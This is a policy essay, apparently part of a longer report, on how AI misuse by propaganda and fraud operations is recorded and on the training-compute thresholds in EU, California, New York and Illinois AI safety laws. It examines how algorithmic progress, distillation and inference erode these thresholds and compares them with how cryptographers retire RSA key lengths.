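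Several campaigns have continued to spend heavily on things other than generating text. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of an effort by Chinese law enforcement to suppress dissent as "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained". In August 2026, OpenAI described a Russian operation built around a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, which published a "sovereignty index" that praised Russia and denigrated Western countries. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the institute's articles. OpenAI had not previously disrupted a Russian operation that went to such lengths, which suggests that the operators valued an appearance of authority more than a large volume of posts.

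This record is seriously incomplete because OpenAI can describe only the operations it catches. A campaign that runs an open model on its own computers leaves no trace in OpenAI's accounts, and successful campaigns may be better at hiding. Musser found that monitoring by companies does little to raise propagandists' costs when good open models are available. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that misuse of its products has limited effects. The record is therefore better evidence that cheap text doesn't guarantee an audience than of how much propaganda succeeds.

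Language models made propaganda cheaper to write, but the cost of writing probably wasn't what kept most campaigns from reaching people. Free computing would therefore give the same operators more posts but not necessarily more readers. States were also never likely to be short of compute. Musser concluded that even governments running many large campaigns a year would gain little financially from training their own models for the purpose.

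Fraud depends much less than propaganda on a mass audience. A swindler needs only a few victims who keep replying, but somebody has to conduct each conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Its members wrote some messages with ChatGPT and used an automated chatbot as well, a combination that OpenAI called unusual. If such chatbots can keep victims talking, lower labour costs could increase fraud even while propaganda finds few readers.

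## Which safety rules rest on compute, and how fast do they age?

Lawmakers use training compute to decide which AI developers to supervise. The European Union sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10²⁶. Training runs are growing, so more models cross these thresholds each year, and a fixed threshold ends up covering models that are no longer exceptional. It also misses capable models, because better methods let models below the threshold do what once took a much larger training run.

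### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has two tiers. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would qualify, so its provider would have to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

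Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, when its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The provider then has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It must also assess and reduce the model's risks, report incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

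In the EU, exceeding the compute threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The provider can try to rebut this, as Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, under a provision that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* reproduces. The criteria include benchmark results and the number of users.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly usable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a short report on it before release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing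 catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. The governor signed an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and it will take effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). Illinois followed in July 2026 and added a yearly independent audit (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026).

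| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August | 10²⁵ | Risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ | Model and incident reports, plus a risk plan for large companies |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 10²⁶ | As in California, with faster incident reports |
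| Illinois SB 315 | Risk plans and audits from January 2028 | 10²⁶ | As in California, plus audits of large companies |
| US executive order of 2023 | Rescinded in January 2025 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the federal government |

The US threshold of 10²⁶ operations first appeared in President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers to report large training runs and the results of safety tests. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. AlphaFold, which used about 10²⁰, would have fallen below the lower threshold by a factor of a thousand.

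### Who can change the number, and in which direction?

The EU's threshold is the easiest to change because the Commission can amend it without a new law. Article 51 obliges the Commission to do so when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. In 2026 the Commission described the threshold as under review, but the official text of 27 July still set it at 10²⁵.

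An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General redefine which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The Department of Technology instead recommends changes each year, and the Legislature decides. The department took comments on the definitions until June 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The Reason Foundation argues in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that the law's value depends on whether the state keeps its definition up to date. In New York, the responsible office can write rules to implement the Act and will suggest amendments from 2028, but it has no explicit power to change the threshold.

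Lawmakers who update a compute threshold have to decide whether it should single out the largest training runs or cover every model above a fixed level of capability. Suppose the largest runs grow fivefold a year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. After two years, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have to rise to 2.5 × 10²⁶ to single out the largest runs, but fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ to cover every model at least as capable as those that first needed 10²⁵. These two thresholds differ by a factor of 225.

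Both the EU and California lean towards raising the compute threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the aim as continuing to single out the most advanced models, and SB 53 calls for a definition that fits models "at the frontier". But SB 53 also states that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may be necessary if they do. Raising the threshold would leave out more of those models.

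Leaving the thresholds unchanged also causes problems, because more models will exceed them over time. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Training is also getting cheaper. At $2.50 an hour for an H100 running at 30% of its peak speed, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $23 million. If chips keep improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, the same run will cost about $10 million two years later, which many more companies could afford.

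A cost threshold, by contrast, exempts larger training runs as compute gets cheaper. New York's original bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million, according to the New York State Senate. On the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $230 million now and will cost less than $100 million in a little over two years. After that, a model could exceed the compute threshold and still fall outside the law because its training cost too little. Lawmakers later dropped the cost condition.

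### How a model gets past a threshold

Better methods are the most predictable way. If methods improve threefold a year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP takes 10²⁵/3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁴, two years later. Suppose lawmakers believe that danger begins at 10²⁶ FLOP and set the threshold at 10²⁵ to be safe. By the margin formula from the first section, that tenfold buffer lasts ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1 years. Other estimates of algorithmic progress give very different results:

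| Improvement in methods per year | Compute needed after two years for what took 10²⁵ FLOP | How long a tenfold buffer lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 4.9 years |
| 1.88 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1 year |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 7 months |

If the compute needed to train a given model fell tenfold each year, a model at the EU's "systemic risk" threshold could be trained two years later with the minimum compute that the EU sets for an ordinary general-purpose model. This is the highest rate and the least certain, but even at the lowest rate the gap between the two thresholds would close within five years.

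Distillation can be faster, because a small model learns from a large one that is already trained. Training a 27-billion-parameter student on 10 trillion tokens written by a larger model takes 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. The EU also counts the computation used to generate training text. If the teacher uses 100 billion parameters for each token, writing the text adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is about a third of the EU threshold, even if training the teacher took fifty times the threshold.

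The bill in the New York State Senate's records addressed this problem by also covering models produced by distilling a frontier model. According to the legal news site Mondaq, a separate cost test of $5 million applied to these models. At the hardware prices above, $5 million buys about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fortieth of the general threshold. The amended Act dropped the clause on distillation.

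The EU has a partial remedy. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a smaller variant still counts as general-purpose if the larger model behind it met the test. The basic duties then apply, but the stricter ones don't automatically apply to a small student model, and an outsider who trains a new model on answers purchased from another may not be making a "variant".

Inference is the remaining gap, because the computation a finished model uses to reason doesn't count as training. SB 53 counts the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, so the gap is narrower than it would be under a threshold based on pretraining alone. But the same model may have very different capabilities for two customers who run it with very different amounts of computation, and a single training-compute figure can't reflect that.

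### Strong models below the line

In December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 beat GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions. Phi 4 has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which works out to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a twelfth of the EU threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold. The compute needed to reach GPT-4's score on this one test therefore fell about 25-fold in 21 months. Part of the gain came from training on text that larger models had written, so it reflects distillation as well as better methods.

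DeepSeek's R1 is a more important case because it was close to the frontier. In January 2025 it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The reinforcement learning that followed added comparatively little compute. R1 therefore reached this level with about a third of the compute in the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of that in the American one.

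Models that run on a laptop can train on even more data before they reach the compute thresholds. Qwen 3.8 27B would have to train on 62 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and on 620 trillion to reach 10²⁶, if we don't count reinforcement learning.

These cases show that lawmakers can't infer from a model's small training run that its abilities are years behind. They don't prove that the thresholds have already missed a dangerous model, since Phi 4 matched GPT-4 on only one set of questions and GPT-4 itself caused no catastrophe. The EU can designate a model that falls below its compute threshold, but California's law has no such provision, so R1's developer would have owed the state no reports on it under SB 53, whatever tests had shown.

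### Companies' own compute triggers

Some companies tried to allow for better methods by using effective compute in their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests after every doubling. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests after every sixfold increase. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, which determines how often each company would have to test:

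| Policy | Increase that triggers new tests | Time between tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | 3 months |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 6 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 8 months |

Anthropic also set a sixfold safety buffer. Its tests were supposed to trigger an alarm at the capability a model would reach with a sixth of the effective compute needed for the dangerous level. If the danger begins at 600 units, the alarm is set at 100. A model at 99 units passes, and its developer tests it again by 396, well before 600. The buffer works because it is larger than the interval between tests. But the developer has to pause or add protection soon after an alarm, because a sixfold buffer lasts only eight months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

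Effective compute is hard to measure once developers rely on reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, although o3 was far more capable (see the section on sudden gains). A company that calculated effective compute from that loss would have recorded almost no increase and might have skipped the tests. Anthropic and Google DeepMind partly anticipated this by also requiring tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning.

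Later policies relied less on these multiples. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but added an alternative trigger of six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. It also replaced the fixed buffer with forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next tests. In its February 2025 revision, Google DeepMind promised to test its most powerful models regularly and gave no multiple. OpenAI's April 2025 revision applied to every new frontier model, and to agents and updates that substantially increased capability. Anthropic's third version, from February 2026, centres on risk reports that the company publishes every three to six months.

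State laws have since brought raw compute thresholds back into company policy. According to Crowell & Moring, OpenAI designed the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May 2026 to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois. All three states use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define the models they cover.

### The case for a crude measure

A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, but can't test its capabilities until the model exists. Ten thousand H100s running at 30% of their peak speed perform about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP a day, so a company that books them for 39 days knows it will cross 10²⁵ FLOP. Pinsent Masons point out that the AI Act's preamble relies on developers knowing this early, because they have to allocate computing resources well in advance.

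SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first two criteria well but is harder to verify. Outsiders can estimate a training run's compute from a company's chips and data centres, but Epoch AI has little data on closed models released since early 2025. To check a developer's figure, a regulator needs the power to demand records.

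A high threshold also spares small companies. A few firms provide most of the money for the largest training runs, and they can afford to write safety reports. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report information, so covering a harmless model adds little burden.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to decide which models to examine more closely, not to settle how dangerous a model is. The EU's threshold comes close to this, since the Commission can add and remove models after examining them. California's threshold works this way only for models above it. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators deliberately excluded models below the threshold, so for those models the filter is also the final decision. Developers may report incidents involving them but don't have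 to.

### What could replace it?

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on the study that preceded SB 53, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) accept compute thresholds for now if lawmakers combine them with other measures. But they expect any threshold to become obsolete, partly because of more efficient algorithms, distillation and inference, so they want definitions that officials can update quickly, regularly and easily. SB 53 addresses regularity with an annual report, but changing the definitions still requires a new law.

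Sara Hooker is more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work. She proposes thresholds that move with the field and a risk score that combines compute with other measures. A moving threshold would keep the rules from covering too many models. It wouldn't help with small models that catch up in capability, because it would rise with the largest training runs, further above the compute that small models use.

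Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested in 2025 regulating companies instead of models, with duties that depend on how much a company spends on AI research and development. A company then couldn't escape these duties by distilling its best model or relying on inference. The state laws partly follow this idea with their $500 million revenue condition, but it adds duties only for companies that have already crossed the compute threshold. Neither approach would cover a small company with an unusually efficient model.

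The federal government has tried measuring capability directly. An executive order of June 2026 told agencies to develop a classified test of how good models are at hacking and to set the score above which a model is a "covered frontier model" (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). Developers can choose to give the government early access to such a model for up to 30 days (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

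Such a test could catch an efficient model trained with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP. But it does badly on California's three criteria, since developers can't know the result before training and outsiders can't check a classified score. It also covers only hacking, and a model that scores poorly on it might still be dangerous in biology. Lawmakers could combine the two methods, using a fairly low compute threshold to decide which developers must run inexpensive tests and the results to decide whether stricter duties apply. They could then keep the threshold low without imposing audits on hundreds of developers.

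California can still choose which companies to cover. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists this choice among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

### How cryptographers retire a key

Cryptographers have long relied on limits to computation, and they plan for those limits to fail. The security of RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its two prime factors. A key's length is the length of that number in bits. The US standards agency NIST stopped approving 1,024-bit keys for new digital signatures after 2013. Its 2024 draft plan would discourage 2,048-bit keys after 2030 and end the use of RSA after 2035, because of the threat from quantum computers.

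Researchers test these judgements in public by factoring numbers from a published list. The record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026. PostQuantum.com reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition then factored an 862-bit number, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 sixteen days later. Both used AI coding agents to adapt existing software to GPUs and ran it on idle machines. Weis said many organisations with large GPU fleets could now break 1,024-bit keys.

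A standard formula for the best known factoring method shows how much harder longer keys are to break. The last column shows how long the margin would last if attackers' resources and methods together improved threefold a year.

| Key length | Work compared with RSA-896 | Time until an attacker catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | About a seventh | – |
| 896 bits | 1 | – |
| 1,024 bits | About 30 times | 3 years |
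| 2,048 bits | About 35 billion times | 22 years |

NIST withdrew its approval of 1,024-bit keys almost 13 years before the public factoring record reached even 896 bits. No AI threshold has a comparable buffer. At the same rate of improvement, a tenfold margin lasts 2.1 years. That is less than the time between the EU's political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023 and the start of the Commission's enforcement powers.

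AI regulators could adopt expiry dates for compute thresholds. A law could state the threshold, the rate of progress it assumes, and a date on which the threshold lapses or drops automatically unless officials renew it. Under SB 53, by contrast, the old threshold stays in force if the Legislature ignores the annual report.

They could also keep a public record, with a standards agency publishing each year the least training compute anyone had used to pass a fixed set of capability tests. Phi 4 would have been an early entry. If that amount fell faster than the rate assumed in the law, the expiry date would be moved earlier.

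The factoring record also shows why regulators should treat such a list with caution. It did not change for more than six years, then rose by 67 bits in just over two weeks, an increase that takes about seven times as much work. The software and much of the hardware already existed. The old record reflected only what people had tried and published, and an attacker could have done more in secret. A list of small but capable models would have the same weakness because companies don't publish everything they train.

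The comparison fails in other respects. Factoring is a single task, and anyone can check the answer by multiplying two numbers, whereas a model has many abilities, its test results are open to dispute, and no formula converts training compute into danger. Quantum computers could also invalidate the factoring table, but cryptographers at least know which method would do it.

A longer key also protects its owner directly, because it adds far more work for the attacker than for the owner. A compute threshold only determines which developers have to test their models and report on them, so changing it doesn't make any attack harder. The owner of a key that has become too weak can replace it and reject the old one, although messages that an attacker has already copied remain exposed. Similarly, once a developer has published a model's parameters, lowering the threshold can't recover the copies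 people have already downloaded.
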